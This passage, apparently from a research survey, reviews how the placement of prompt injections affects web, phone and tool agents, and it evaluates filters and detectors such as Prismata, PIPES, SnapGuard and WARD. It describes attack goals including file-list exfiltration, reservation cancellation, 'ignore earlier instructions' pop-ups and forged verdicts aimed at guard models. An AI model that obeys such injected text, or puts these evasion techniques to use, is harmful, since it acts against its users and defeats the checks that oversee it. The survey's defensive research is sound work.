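An injection's position can matter even when the agent never sees the screen. Korgul and colleagues tested agents that read only the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page that browsers produce for screen readers. The tree lists headings, links and text in order but has no colours or sizes, so nothing in it is visually prominent.

The researchers placed their messages in four parts of a LinkedIn copy that ordinary users can edit. The agent's job was to find out from John Smith's profile which countries he could work in. In one version of the request, the user told the agent to read his "About" section, and in the other, the user only told it to check the profile. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the injected button or link. The average ASR for three open-weight models was:

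| Place of the injection | User mentions "About" | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's post in the feed | 1% | 4% |
| John Smith's post in the feed | 7% | 9% |
| Recommendations on his profile | 20% | 29% |
| "About" section of his profile | 59% | 52% |

The placement sensitivity is 58 points with the first request and 48 with the second. Wording mattered less than placement in the study's main benchmark, which covered 3,780 runs on six websites and had an overall ASR of 25%. The ASR ranged from 18% to 32% across seven kinds of persuasion, such as appeals to authority or to what other users had done, and from 15% to 31% across five techniques for manipulating language models. Mentioning the user's task in the injected message raised the average ASR from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery site.

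This seems to reverse the result for pop-ups, where wording mattered far more than position. But the comparison is loose here too, since the test of position used one website and half of the models. Lu and colleagues also searched for effective wording, whereas Korgul and colleagues combined ready-made templates, and how much wording seems to matter depends on how hard the researchers tried to improve it.

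Placement may matter so much because the ASR counts every run, including those in which the agent never reached the injected text or barely looked at it. An agent checking John Smith's right to work has no reason to study someone else's post, but it is likely to read his "About" section closely. When the user mentioned that section, the attack became more successful there and less successful everywhere else, which is consistent with success depending on what the agent reads. The study therefore doesn't show that agents trust an "About" section more than a recommendation.

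The ranking also varied by model. When the user had not said where to look, injected recommendations succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 more often than injections in the "About" section. The results for individual models also don't match the averages exactly, so the percentages in the table are less certain than they appear.

Whether the agent trusts a region or only has to read it makes little practical difference to a defender. On the booking page, an agent asked for the cheapest room reads the prices, while an agent asked about noise reads the guest reviews. The most exposed region changes with the user's request, and a fixed list of dangerous regions would not account for that change.

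Lu and colleagues suggest an "alignment paradox", in which models trained to follow instructions may be more likely to obey a message that looks like an official notice. Their evidence is that pop-ups against GPT-4V and Qwen3-VL needed the fewest rewrites, but these models differ from the others in many ways besides that training. Korgul and colleagues provide evidence against the suggestion, since GPT-5 completed more harmless tasks than any other model in the text-only benchmark and also had the lowest ASR, at 13%. The paradox may still hold for particular messages. Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked through a fake policy notice among a restaurant's reviews, but reported a friendlier message in the same place as suspicious.

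### Phone apps and fine print

A second paper called *MIRAGE* (2026), unrelated to the one on optimised images in ad cards, tested agents on phone screenshots. Its software found areas where users can post content, such as comments, reviews and profiles, and inserted text that suited the app and was meant to trigger a particular action. The researchers made 1,111 altered screenshots from ten apps and showed each to five models. The overall ASR was between 23.0% and 30.2%, depending on the model.

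The differences between apps were larger. Averaged over the models, the attack worked in 43% of trials on Amazon, 35% on X and 30% on both Facebook and Temu, but only 21% on WhatsApp and 20% on TikTok. The researchers attribute this to the space each app gives to users' posts. Amazon shows long reviews, while a chat bubble or a short caption leaves the attacker less room. That is plausible, but they didn't measure the area or hold it constant, and the apps also differed in their tasks and layouts.

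The mobile *MIRAGE* tests placement more directly by replacing the part of its software that finds suitable regions with a simple rule that chooses the largest block of text on the screen. The attack success rate fell by 12 points on both models tested, from 33% to 21% on GPT-4o-mini and from 24% to 12% on Qwen3-VL-32B. With only 100 screenshots in one condition and 86 in the other, each drop is close to what chance could produce. The software also wrote new text for each region, so the message changed along with its position, and the drops don't measure the effect of position alone.

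The attacks' success depended more on the action the attacker wanted than on the app. Messages that told the agent to wait, swipe or follow a link worked in up to 88% of trials, while those that aimed at a less common action, such as a long press, worked much less often. Some of these successes may be ordinary mistakes, because the researchers did not measure how often the agents waited or swiped on the original screenshots, without the attacker's message. They also looked at only one action per screenshot, so an attack counts as successful even if the agent would have recovered at the next step.

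In a sample of 200 altered screenshots, the realism of the injected text made no measurable difference to how many models it fooled (correlation −0.03). This agrees with the pop-up pilot, in which appearance had little effect.

Attackers can also use regions that people habitually skip. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) describes fine-print injection, which hides a harmful instruction in a privacy policy or terms of service. GUI agents in the study were broadly vulnerable to it because they tended to read and act on unimportant text as readily as on the rest of the page. Unchecked text is therefore unsafe even in a region that few people read, and a person watching the agent would be unlikely to notice the instruction.

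This need not contradict the steep drop for small text in *Repeat-After-Me*, because fine print can be easy for a model to read even when people find it too dull to look at, particularly if the agent receives the page as text. Legal terms may also carry some authority that a guest review lacks, because their normal purpose is to state conditions.

### The trust region effect in files and tools

The clearest evidence that agents give some regions more weight than others comes from outside graphical interfaces. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, tested agents that work with files, code and online tools and receive their contents as text. They built 30 long tasks in which an agent has to read many different sources, and put an identical message into one source at a time. To separate trust from exposure, they counted only the runs in which the agent had actually read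 the message:

ASR(*ℓ*) = P(attack succeeds | agent read the injection, *ℓ*)

where *ℓ* is the injection's location. This condition removes the main weakness of the LinkedIn test.

In coding tasks, GPT-5.4 followed the message 2.6 times as often when it was in a documentation file (a README or a TODO list) as when it was in a code or data file. Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect. They infer trust from the models' behaviour and did not look inside the models for its cause. One possible reason is that a TODO list, unlike a table of temperatures, is meant to hold instructions.

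The ratio of 2.6 is an average over seven attack goals with very different results. When the message asked GPT-5.4 to write a list of all the project's files to a place where the attacker could collect it, the agent complied in 86% of runs if the message was in the README, 30% if it was in a data file and 19% if it was in a code file. When the message asked the agent to delete a system file, it never did so, wherever the message was. When the message asked for a discriminatory scholarship function, the agent complied in 10% of runs if the message was in a code file and 0% if it was in the README. A trusted location seems to help the attacker most when the request could pass for ordinary work.

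The most effective places to put an injected message also varied between models. When GPT-4o worked with online tools, it followed messages in web pages or reviews in 55–64% of runs and messages in emails in 19–36%. Gemini-3.1-Pro was more susceptible to messages in shared documents and calendar entries. A list of risky regions made for one model may therefore be wrong for another. When GPT-5.4 was asked to predict the best places for an attack, it did not reliably beat a fixed ranking based on past success rates.

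Some of the differences between sources are small. In a further test of 1,440 runs, Guo and colleagues changed the order in which GPT-5.4 read four workplace applications. The ASR ranged from 1.4% for the issue tracker Jira to 6.9% for the chat application Slack. It ranged from 3.5% to 6.8% depending on whether the agent read the injected source first, second, third or last. The researchers conclude that the source matters more than the reading order. The ASR did vary more by source than by order, but most of the margins of error overlap.

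Within a single source, attacks worked best at the end, whereas in *Repeat-After-Me* they worked best at the top, so the top of the page is not always the best position for injected text. GPT-4o followed the message in 39.5% of runs when it was at the start and 51.2% when it was at the end. The difference was smaller in the workplace tasks and negligible in coding, at 12.6% against 13.0%. Guo and colleagues suggest that text near the end has more influence because it is closer to the agent's next action.

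The study also revisits Lu and colleagues' question by changing first the place and then the wording of an attack on GPT-4o. On attack goals that its software had not trained on, moving a standard message from a random source to the one with the best past results raised the ASR from 25.6% to 34.7%, and better wording raised it further to 62.7%. On unfamiliar user tasks, the better source raised the ASR from 38.8% to 77.1%, and better wording then added less than 5 points. Wording contributed more in the first test and place in the second, so neither is the bottleneck in general. The order of the changes also affects how much each appears to contribute, because an attack that already succeeds 77% of the time has less room to improve.

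The fixed message rarely worked on the newest models. GPT-5.6's ASR was 0.6% in coding and zero in the other two settings, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never exceeded 2.6%. Gemini-3.1-Pro, by contrast, reached 67% in coding. The GPT and Claude rates are too low for placement to make a visible difference, so they can't show whether these models treat all sources alike. A stronger message might bring the differences back. In *Repeat-After-Me*, an unrefined line succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in 4% of trials, too few to reveal an effect of position. The 46-point difference appeared only with lines refined by the search.

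## Filtering a page by its structure before the agent reads it

The trust region effect suggests that agents already give some sources more weight than others, but the favoured sources differ between models. A filter that runs before the agent can make this weighting explicit by identifying who wrote each part of a page and removing what the user's task doesn't need.

An element's position on the screen is a poor guide to its author. Style rules can draw an advertisement above the booking form or between two hotels. Its place in the DOM is more informative, because sites build their pages from templates. Every guest review sits inside the same kind of container, and the container often has a revealing name. On the booking page, the chain of elements leading to the button on the false session notice might be:

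`html > body > main > aside class="sponsored" > iframe > div > button "Sign in"`

The site's developers wrote everything up to and including the iframe, and the stranger wrote the rest. Moving the notice elsewhere on the screen doesn't change this chain, so a filter based on ancestry treats the notice the same way wherever it appears.

### How Prismata labels elements

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) puts a filter of this kind between the browser and the agent. Each time the agent is about to act, Prismata captures the page and finds every element the agent could click or fill in. For each one, it gives a language model only the user's task and the element's path of ancestors from the root of the DOM. The model decides whether the task calls for using the element. Villa and colleagues call this step the action gate. A guest's review can't influence the gate's decision about a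 "Cancel reservation" button elsewhere on the page, because the model isn't given the review.

The gate is less reliable when the stranger's own words are on the path, as they are for the button on the session notice. Prismata therefore labels the path a second time, using a rule from a security model that K. J. Biba published in 1977. Biba wanted to stop unreliable data from corrupting reliable data. His model gives every program *s* and every piece of data *o* an integrity level *I*, and imposes two conditions:

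- No read down: *s* may read *o* only if *I*(*o*) ≥ *I*(*s*).
- No write up: *s* may write to *o* only if *I*(*o*) ≤ *I*(*s*).

Prismata adapts these conditions by revealing the path *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ to a labelling model one element at a time. To label *e*ⱼ, the model receives only *e*₁ to *e*ⱼ, without their other children. Prismata fixes that label before revealing the next element, and no element can have a more trusted label than its parent. The label records who supplied the content: the site's developers, a user, a hosted party such as a marketplace seller, or an external source such as an advertiser. If a heading such as "Guest reviews" or a class name such as "sponsored" shows that outsiders' content follows, the label applies to everything below it, and the model never reads that content. The match with Biba's rule is imperfect, because the model has to read the element it is labelling,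 which may contain a stranger's words.

A separate model sees the task but none of the page, and decides which of the four origins the task needs. Ordinary code then removes the unneeded content from the agent's copy of the page. It makes the remaining outsiders' content read-only by taking away the identifiers that the agent would need to click it. The gate and the Biba step each assign a permission level, and the stricter one applies:

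cap(*e*) = min(cap_gate(*e*), cap_Biba(*e*))

The same code also rejects any click that exceeds the element's permission.

### The booking page under Prismata

The session notice could mislead the action gate because the path to its button ends in "Sign in", a label the stranger chose. But the Biba step reaches the word "sponsored" first, labels the region as external and stops. Comparing room prices doesn't require advertisements, so the notice should never appear in the agent's copy of the page.

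Suppose the user asks whether a hotel is noisy, and a guest has written a review instructing the agent to cancel the user's reservation. The task needs the reviews, so Prismata keeps them as read-only text, and the agent reads the instruction. But the gate should already have disabled the "Cancel reservation" button as irrelevant to noise. The guest can still lie about the noise, but Villa and colleagues don't aim to stop such attacks, because a false review works without exceeding the permissions the task requires.

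Hotel listings are harder. The hotelier wrote the description, but the "See availability" button beside it belongs to the site. If Prismata labels the whole listing as hosted-party content, the button becomes read-only, and the agent can read the price but can't open the hotel's page. If it labels only the description that way, the button still works. The outcome depends on how the site nests its elements. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need full access to outsiders' content and leave those to future work.

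They also assume that the browser confines an advertiser's code to a sandboxed frame. An ad that can run code in the main page could attach its notice directly to `body` under a class name that looks like the site's own, and the filter, relying on ancestry, would then mistake the notice for the site's content.

### What the Prismata tests measured

To find out how often real pages suit this method, Villa and colleagues collected 5,664 pages, half from Common Crawl and half from recorded browsing tasks. A language model picked out 90,408 samples of untrusted content. Only 1,086 (1.2%) lay on a path to an element the agent could click or fill in. In 992 of these, a cue such as a heading or class name came before that element. The other 94, or 0.10% of all samples, could expose both labelling steps to untrusted text.

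The 1.2% figure describes ordinary content, most of which has nothing to click. An attacker who wants a click will supply a button, so the session notice belongs among the 1,086 cases with something to click. The more relevant figure for the notice is therefore 8.7%, the share of those cases with no earlier cue (94 of 1,086). Villa and colleagues reduce the 94 to 15 by excluding 79 ordinary links. They argue that following a link within a well-built site changes nothing, and that links to other sites fall outside the attacks they cover. The notice's button leads to another site, so their argument doesn't show that it is safe. A language model also judged whether each path contained a cue, so the count may be affected by the same blind spots as the models that do the labelling.

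Villa and colleagues then tested Prismata on WebArena, a benchmark built from working copies of common types of website. The agent was GPT-5.4-mini, which read each page as an accessibility tree. They attacked it with three types of pop-up and counted an attack as successful if the agent interacted with the pop-up.

| Condition | ASR without filter | ASR with filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
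|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| False report that the task is complete | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| No attack | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |

With the filter, the average attack success rate fell from 85.5% to 0.7%. Pop-ups are a favourable test for this filter because few tasks need them, so removing them does little harm. Injections in content that a task needs were tested much less. On WASP, a benchmark that plants injections in users' content, one of 42 attacks succeeded without the filter and none with it, but that is too few successes to show an effect.

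Without an attack, the filter lowered the agent's task success by 3.3 points, or about 11% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Some of that loss probably comes from labels that are too strict. On 20 harmless pages that an expert also labelled, GPT-5.4-nano withheld about 17% of the elements the expert would have allowed. The expert would have withheld only 1.3% of the elements the model let through. Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall balance of the two kinds of error.

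The extra model calls raised the cost of a 20-task run from $1.11 to $1.62, even though Prismata reuses labels when pages share a layout. The total time for model requests rose from about 1,650 to 4,130 seconds, although some ran at the same time.

Prismata covers reasoning-level attacks that arrive as text, whatever their wording. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, hijacked agents with adversarial trigger strings embedded in a page's HTML. Because Prismata filters by origin, it would remove such a string as readily as an injection written in ordinary language. If the agent also receives screenshots, this defence would not protect it from an adversarially tuned image, as Villa and colleagues acknowledge, because Prismata filters only text.

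### Masking content before the browser draws it

A screenshot agent needs protection earlier, before the screenshot is taken. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) hide outsiders' elements in the browser, so the screenshot shows labelled placeholders instead. The mask covers pictures as well as text. On the booking page, it would hide the session notice and the optimised picture of a pool, whether the picture was in the ad slot or in a hotel's listing. Masking therefore works against both perception-level and reasoning-level attacks, as long as the region is labelled correctly.

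When the agent needs hidden information, it queries a second, isolated model about one element. The answer can only be true or false, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. To find the cheapest room, for example, the agent could request each hidden price as a number. This restriction keeps planted instructions from reaching the agent, but it doesn't prevent false values. A hotelier who manipulated the second model could make it report €40 for a €90 room. Nikolić and colleagues identified similar weaknesses on the code-hosting site GitLab, where the agent might mistake an attacker's project for the one the user meant. They suggest querying all the candidates at once and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering.

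The second model receives an element's visible text, so in this form it probably couldn't determine whether a hotel's photograph shows a pool. On GitLab, four of 41 task types also required free text (names, email addresses or file contents), and the agent could complete these only if the user approved the extracted text.

On 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, agents did about as well with masking as without it, but cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much. When Nikolić and colleagues attacked Claude Sonnet 4 with strengthened WASP injections, the attacks succeeded 17% of the time without a defence, 8% with a warning in the agent's prompt and 0% with masking.

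All these tests used labels written by people. Nikolić and colleagues propose that site owners mark untrusted elements, and found that 15 to 30 selectors (rules that match elements by tag, class or attribute) were enough per site.

For sites without such labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the selectors. It received the page's structure with all text replaced by its length, so no planted sentence could influence it. The test site was Booking.com, where most class names are meaningless strings. Of the element types that either the model or a person had marked as untrusted, the model missed 5.8% and wrongly masked 15.8%. It had help from a short description of the site, which explained that property owners and guests supply the listings, photographs and reviews.

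A selector covers every element of its type, so one omission can expose the same part of every hotel's listing. When Nikolić and colleagues deliberately marked the element that held the injection as trusted in the WASP test, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 6%, close to the rate with a warning alone.

The same words can also appear in several places. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which hides untrusted parts of an accessibility tree behind variables, includes the tree of a forum page as an example. In that tree, the title of a user's post appears as a heading, as a link, in web addresses and as the name of the root, and a filter has to find every copy. A filter that traced ancestors in this tree instead of the DOM would find the user's words at the start of every path. Tidying the tree is not enough. For example, the rule in *Are Online Skill and Memory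 Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) deletes a line of text that its parent's name already contains, but keeps the parent's copy.

### Limiting what each source can claim

A hotelier could write in the hotel's description that the booking site rates it 9.8 out of 10. The claim contains no instruction, and Prismata would keep the description if the task needed it. Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh (2026), in *PIPES*, call such a claim "provenance overreach", because only the site is entitled to report its own ratings. In their example, a restaurant rated 3.9 adds a tag that gives its platform rating as 4.9. An agent told to order from the highest-rated restaurant then chooses it over one with a genuine 4.5. The agent reads the tag exactly as written, so the attack is on its reasoning, although Kariyappa and colleagues describe it as corrupting the agent's perception.

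The PIPES filter checks the data that a tool returns before the agent reads it. A model judges whether each part contains the kind of information expected there, and whether it contradicts or overrides a more trusted source. For data with fixed fields, developers can set the expectations in advance. For example, a restaurant's tag should describe the restaurant, not the platform's opinion of it. For emails and web pages, the model works out what to expect from the agent's earlier steps. If the agent opened an inbox to find a login code from GitHub, the relevant message should contain a code and come from GitHub. In the tests, PIPES deleted any part that failed either check.

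Kariyappa and colleagues gave the attacker up to ten attempts per case and let it see the reasoning of both the agent and the filter. In simulated travel bookings, attacks on Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 25 of 28 cases without a defence and in 2 of 28 with PIPES. Across all six groups of tasks, the average attack success rate fell from 84.7% to 2.3% for that model and from 21.6% to 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Average performance on harmless tasks did not fall for either model.

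These agents called tools and did not operate screens, so the results may not carry over to ordinary web pages, where fields rarely have fixed meanings. PIPES divides a web page by structural markers and puts everything it doesn't recognise into one general part. If that part mixes the site's text with a stranger's, the filter has to keep both or delete both. The checking model also reads the stranger's text, whereas Prismata's labelling steps avoid reading such text wherever they can. PIPES doesn't check facts, so a false price in the price field can pass.

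### Filtering by relevance or visibility

Some filters ignore who wrote the text and keep only what seems relevant to the task. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small model the accessibility tree with numbered lines and has it choose which lines to keep. This shortens the tree by more than half on average, and Kerboua and colleagues report that one variant greatly reduces the success of banner and pop-up attacks. But the small model has to read the injected text, and attackers can make text look relevant. Korgul and colleagues found that injections worked better when they mentioned the user's task, and a relevance filter might be more likely to keep those injections.

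Other filters remove elements that people can't see. These would help against two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler and reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Both used page styling to hide instructions from people.

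Such a filter has to check for more than elements that the page marks as hidden. Khodayari and colleagues found injections in elements marked as hidden on 270 pages, in elements no more than a pixel wide or high on 788, and in clipped elements on 104. Other injections were behind another element or in text too small or pale to notice, and a filter can reliably detect these only after the browser has worked out the layout. The filter may also remove harmless content, such as collapsed menus and labels for screen readers.

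Removing hidden elements mainly protects agents that read the page as text, because most hidden elements never appear in a screenshot. It stops only reasoning-level attacks that people can't see, so it would not stop the pool picture or the session notice, which are both visible.

### Where structure gives no answer

A page's structure shows who supplied a picture, but not whether its pixels are safe. If the user asks for a hotel with an attractive pool, the agent needs the hoteliers' photographs, and correctly labelling their source doesn't reveal whether any have been altered to manipulate the agent. Some pixel attacks also extend beyond a single picture. *WebInject* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) adds a perturbation to the pixel values of the rendered page, which a filter that reads only the element tree would not detect.

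Labels also offer no protection from a site's operator. Both Prismata and the masking method assume that the operator is honest, yet operators had added most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed. A filter that correctly labelled those injections as the site's own would let them through. It would also let through an injection written by a guest if the site displayed the guest's words in a box that looks like the site's own content, such as a featured quotation below the hotel's name.

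Some pages have too little DOM structure to label. Many games and some document editors draw their interface on a canvas, a single element that a script fills with pixels. The DOM then has no separate elements for the buttons, comments or advertisements inside the canvas, so a filter has to keep or remove the whole canvas.

Desktop applications have no DOM. Many provide an accessibility tree, but it doesn't have to record who wrote the text in a document or message. Even on an ordinary website, masking requires control of the browser. If an agent works on a remote desktop and receives only screenshots, the defender can inspect only the pixels.

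## Scanning and altering the screenshot

Detection software can examine a screenshot and stop the agent if it finds an injection. Other software can shift, shrink or blur every screenshot to try to disrupt an optimised image without having to recognise it. Detectors do best against written commands, whereas altering the image mainly helps against attacks that depend on exact pixel values.

### Detection from the pixels alone

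Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, describe a detector that receives only the screenshot, without the user's task or the page's HTML. It makes two checks. The first measures how abruptly brightness changes across the image. If *g* is the size of the change at a pixel, the score is the variance of *g* over all pixels:

*φ* = mean(*g*²) − (mean *g*)²

A page that mixes text, photographs and empty space has a high variance. Du and colleagues expect malicious content to lower it, so SnapGuard flags any screenshot with a variance below 4,450. They chose this threshold so that the first check would flag at most 5% of harmless images. Two harmless examples scored around 17,000, and two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672.

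The second check uses optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the text, then searches it for invitations to click, requests for credentials, offers of links and instructions to override the agent's task. It runs OCR on both the original screenshot and a copy with the nearly white areas turned nearly black to bring out pale text.

The test images follow a collection that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, built for comparing detectors. Du and colleagues used 948 harmless images and 2,185 malicious ones, in eight groups by type of attack. They summarise the results with the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision (*P*) is the share of flagged images that are malicious, and recall (*R*) is the share of malicious images that the detector flags:

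F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and low if either rate is low. SnapGuard scored 0.75 and took 1.81 seconds per image. GPT-4o, prompted to judge each image, scored 0.71 and took 14.50 seconds. The results for each type of attack show a less even contest:

| Images | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by SnapGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Faint page elements with instructions (EIA) | 80% | 80% |
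| Pop-ups | 84% | 70% |
| Users' posts with instructions (WASP) | 92% | 71% |
| VPI-Bench, browser-use attacks | 89% | 82% |
| VPI-Bench, computer-use attacks | 93% | 81% |
| Pixel changes across a whole page (WebInject) | 0% | 53% |
| Altered product photographs, shown alone | 4% | 75% |
| Altered product photographs, within a page | 0% | 13% |
| Harmless pictures, shown alone | 0% | 4% |
| Harmless screenshots | 0% | 14% |

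GPT-4o did at least as well as SnapGuard on every attack that used written instructions. SnapGuard's lead comes entirely from the attacks on pixels, and it shrinks when the altered picture is part of a page. SnapGuard flagged 75% of the altered product photographs when given each one alone, but only 13% of screenshots that contained one. It also flagged 14% of harmless screenshots, so its alarms on full pages were useless for identifying malicious photographs. An agent sees full pages, so SnapGuard would probably miss the picture of a pool on the booking page.

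The first check probably fails here because it averages over the whole screenshot. A 300 × 150 pixel pop-up covers only about 5% of a 1280 × 720 screenshot, and a product photograph may cover less. The second check can't help with a picture that contains no words. It may also cause some of the false alarms, since genuine sign-in pages contain requests for credentials and prompts to click.

F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test. SnapGuard has a recall of 66% and an average false alarm rate of 9%, which would give its reported F1 of 0.75 if harmless and malicious images were equally common. If only 100 of 100,000 screenshots contained an injection, it would catch 66 and wrongly flag about 9,000, so its precision would fall below 1% and its F1 to about 0.01. Its false alarm rate on full screenshots is 14%, as the table shows, so an agent that visited ten unrelated pages would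 have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm. GPT-4o's false alarm rate rounds to zero, which makes it the more usable detector of written commands despite its lower F1.

The other detectors in this comparison did worse. JailGuard makes several slightly changed copies of an image and flags the image if a model's answers to the copies disagree. It flagged 45% of the altered product photographs, but also 54% of harmless pictures. A simple classifier trained on numerical summaries of images caught 44% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 25%. Du and colleagues also used a separate model to extract the words from each screenshot, then ran five text detectors on them. The best of these, PromptArmor, caught 29% of attacks, and the other four each caught at most 7%. Extracting the words took almost 79 seconds per image.

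*WAInjectBench* reports a similar divide among 12 detectors for text and images. Some caught explicit instructions and visible image changes with moderate to high accuracy, but largely failed when the attack contained no explicit instruction or changed the pixels imperceptibly. Combining several detectors caught more attacks but raised slightly more false alarms.

### Detectors that also receive the task and the HTML

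A detector that is given the user's request can judge whether a message on the page is relevant to it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgentGuard*, trained two vision-language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to read the user's request, the screenshot and the text of the HTML. The guard model writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. It runs while the agent chooses its next action, and the agent's software holds that action until the verdict arrives. If the guard raises an alert, the user can allow the action or end the task.

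For training, GPT-5 wrote web pages on 164 topics in 230 visual styles, and the researchers inserted unrelated instructions at random positions in some of them. On 1,000 pages made the same way, the larger guard caught 98.4% of injections with no false alarms. It did less well with pop-ups on popular websites, where its recall was 90.2%, its precision 91.3% and its accuracy 91.1%. These figures imply that it flagged about 8% of the harmless pages. In two failures that Chen and colleagues describe, the guard at first identified the injected instruction in its written reasoning but still cleared the page.

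In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained smaller guards (0.8 and 2 billion parameters) on far more data. The two papers share their first two authors. The WARD training set has 177,585 samples from 709 web addresses and ten imitation platforms, such as email services and shops. The researchers put both attacks and harmless text into pop-ups, banners, footers, posts and messages, so a guard that merely learned to distrust pop-ups would do badly on this data.

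Cao and colleagues also tested the earlier guards. The false alarms and lost tasks below come from an agent running GPT-4o on WebArena, and the times are for the same benchmark:

| Guard | Pop-ups caught | VPI-Bench attacks caught | Steps wrongly flagged | Tasks lost | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard-4B | 37.6% | 89.5% | 7.2% | 5.9% | 8.8 s |
| WebAgentGuard-8B | 76.1% | 78.1% | 13.1% | 7.9% | 10.0 s |
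| WARD-0.8B | 100% | 100% | 0.26% | 0.37% | 2.2 s |
| WARD-2B | 100% | 100% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 2.4 s |

On new pages built in the same way as its training data, the smaller WARD model had a recall of 99.6% and a precision of 99.1%. It wouldn't usually make the user wait longer, because it runs alongside the agents, which needed 3.6 to 12 seconds per step in these tests. SnapGuard would add 1.81 seconds to every step if the agent had to wait for a verdict before reading the screenshot. But SnapGuard runs on an ordinary processor, while Cao and colleagues timed WARD on an H200, an expensive data-centre GPU.

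Chen and colleagues measured much longer times for WebAgentGuard than its developers had reported. The smaller guard took 2.15 seconds and the larger one 3.24, also on a single H200. Different software settings might explain the gap, but the guard keeps up with the agent only at the shorter times. The larger guard also caught 87.6% of VPI-Bench attacks in the first paper but 78.1% in the second. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for WARD's lower false alarm rate than for any exact difference in speed or recall.

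WARD's perfect scores depend on training data that covers many forms of attack. A version trained only on content inserted into existing pages, such as pop-ups and banners, caught 76.5% of VPI-Bench attacks. A version trained only on users' posts and messages caught 81.2% of pop-ups. A version trained on both kinds of data caught at least 98.7% of the attacks in each test. WARD might therefore catch fewer injections that are presented in a new way.

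Large general models given only a prompt have also improved since GPT-4o. On the WARD test pages, Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 96.4% and GPT-5.4 had 93.4%, and GPT-5.4 caught 99.6% of pop-ups with a precision of 98.2%. These tests contain no optimised images, so the scores are not comparable with SnapGuard's, but they suggest that GPT-4o's 80–93% on written instructions is well below what a current model could reach.

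An attacker can also put text on the page that is aimed at the guard. Chen and colleagues added a line telling the guard to classify the page as safe, at either the start or the end of the HTML. Recall stayed between 90% and 100%, so the line's position made little difference. Cao and colleagues instead planted a forged verdict in the guard's output format. With the forgery in both the HTML and the screenshot, the larger WebAgentGuard's recall on pop-ups fell from 76.1% to 35.6%. WARD-2B's recall fell to 28.5% before it was trained on this type of attack, but was 100% afterwards, although the test forgeries were not among its training examples.

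Cao and colleagues also used another model to rewrite each attack up to ten times in response to the guard's verdicts. The attacks eventually got past WARD-0.8B in 5.6% of cases and WARD-2B in 3.1%. The same attacking model and procedure had produced part of the guards' training data, which probably favoured the guards even though the websites were new.

The false session notice on the booking page may differ from a genuine one only in where its button leads, so it would test these guards in a way that the benchmarks may not. Both WebAgentGuard and WARD reduce the HTML to its text before the guard reads it, which removes the button's address. The guard would have to judge the notice by its relevance to the task.

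WARD also offers little protection against the optimised picture of a pool. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss attacks such as WebInject, which contain no readable instruction. They consider these attacks less practical because the attacker needs access to the model or a similar one and, in WebInject's case, control over how the page appears. The objection about page control does not apply to the pool picture, which the attacker can simply upload.

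### The detector and the model need the same image

WebAgentGuard leaves the final decision about a flagged page to the user, who may see nothing wrong with it. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) overlaid a sentence on Android phone screens at opacities from 2% to 20%. People normally can't see text below about 5% opacity, but six models read the sentence in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level. Four of them, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, read it every time.

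The sentence was only "This is a line of text", so the test measured whether models could read it, not whether they would obey a command in its place. Faint commands did not work on every model in *Repeat-After-Me*, but a model may still read a command that a person can't see.

Software can miss faint text too. SnapGuard inverts only pixels brighter than 240 on a scale from 0 to 255. Black text with opacity *α* on a white page has a brightness of 255 × (1 − *α*). At 10% opacity this is about 230, so SnapGuard turns the page black but leaves the text pale, which makes the words stand out. Below about 6%, the text is also brighter than 240, so SnapGuard inverts it along with the page and the contrast stays as low as before. By this calculation, the step doesn't help reveal black text on a white page at opacities too low for people to see.

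Other differences arise from how a detector processes the image. Zhang and colleagues hid an app's icon in the colour information of an image that looked plain white to people, and a model recognised the icon. SnapGuard's first check measures changes in brightness on a greyscale copy, which discards this information, so the check couldn't find such a pattern.

Even a detector that processed images exactly as the model does could check a different image from the one the model receives. The phone agents in the study saved each screenshot to the phone's storage and fetched it between 50 and 500 milliseconds later. A malicious app could alter the file in that interval, and four of the five agents used file locations that such an app could predict. A detector that checked the screenshot when the phone took it would miss the change. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping screenshots in memory instead.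 The check also has to come after the last step at which another program could change the image.

Resizing can change what an image appears to say. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, made pictures in which broad patterns of light and dark spell out a message that fine texture obscures. Shrinking the picture averages away the texture and leaves the message. An attack counted as successful if a model failed to report the message in the 512 × 512 pixel original but reported it in a smaller copy. With 300 pictures and four closed models, the average attack success rate depended strongly on the smaller size:

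| Size of the smaller copy | Reduction in width | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 times | 58.8% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 times | 17.7% |
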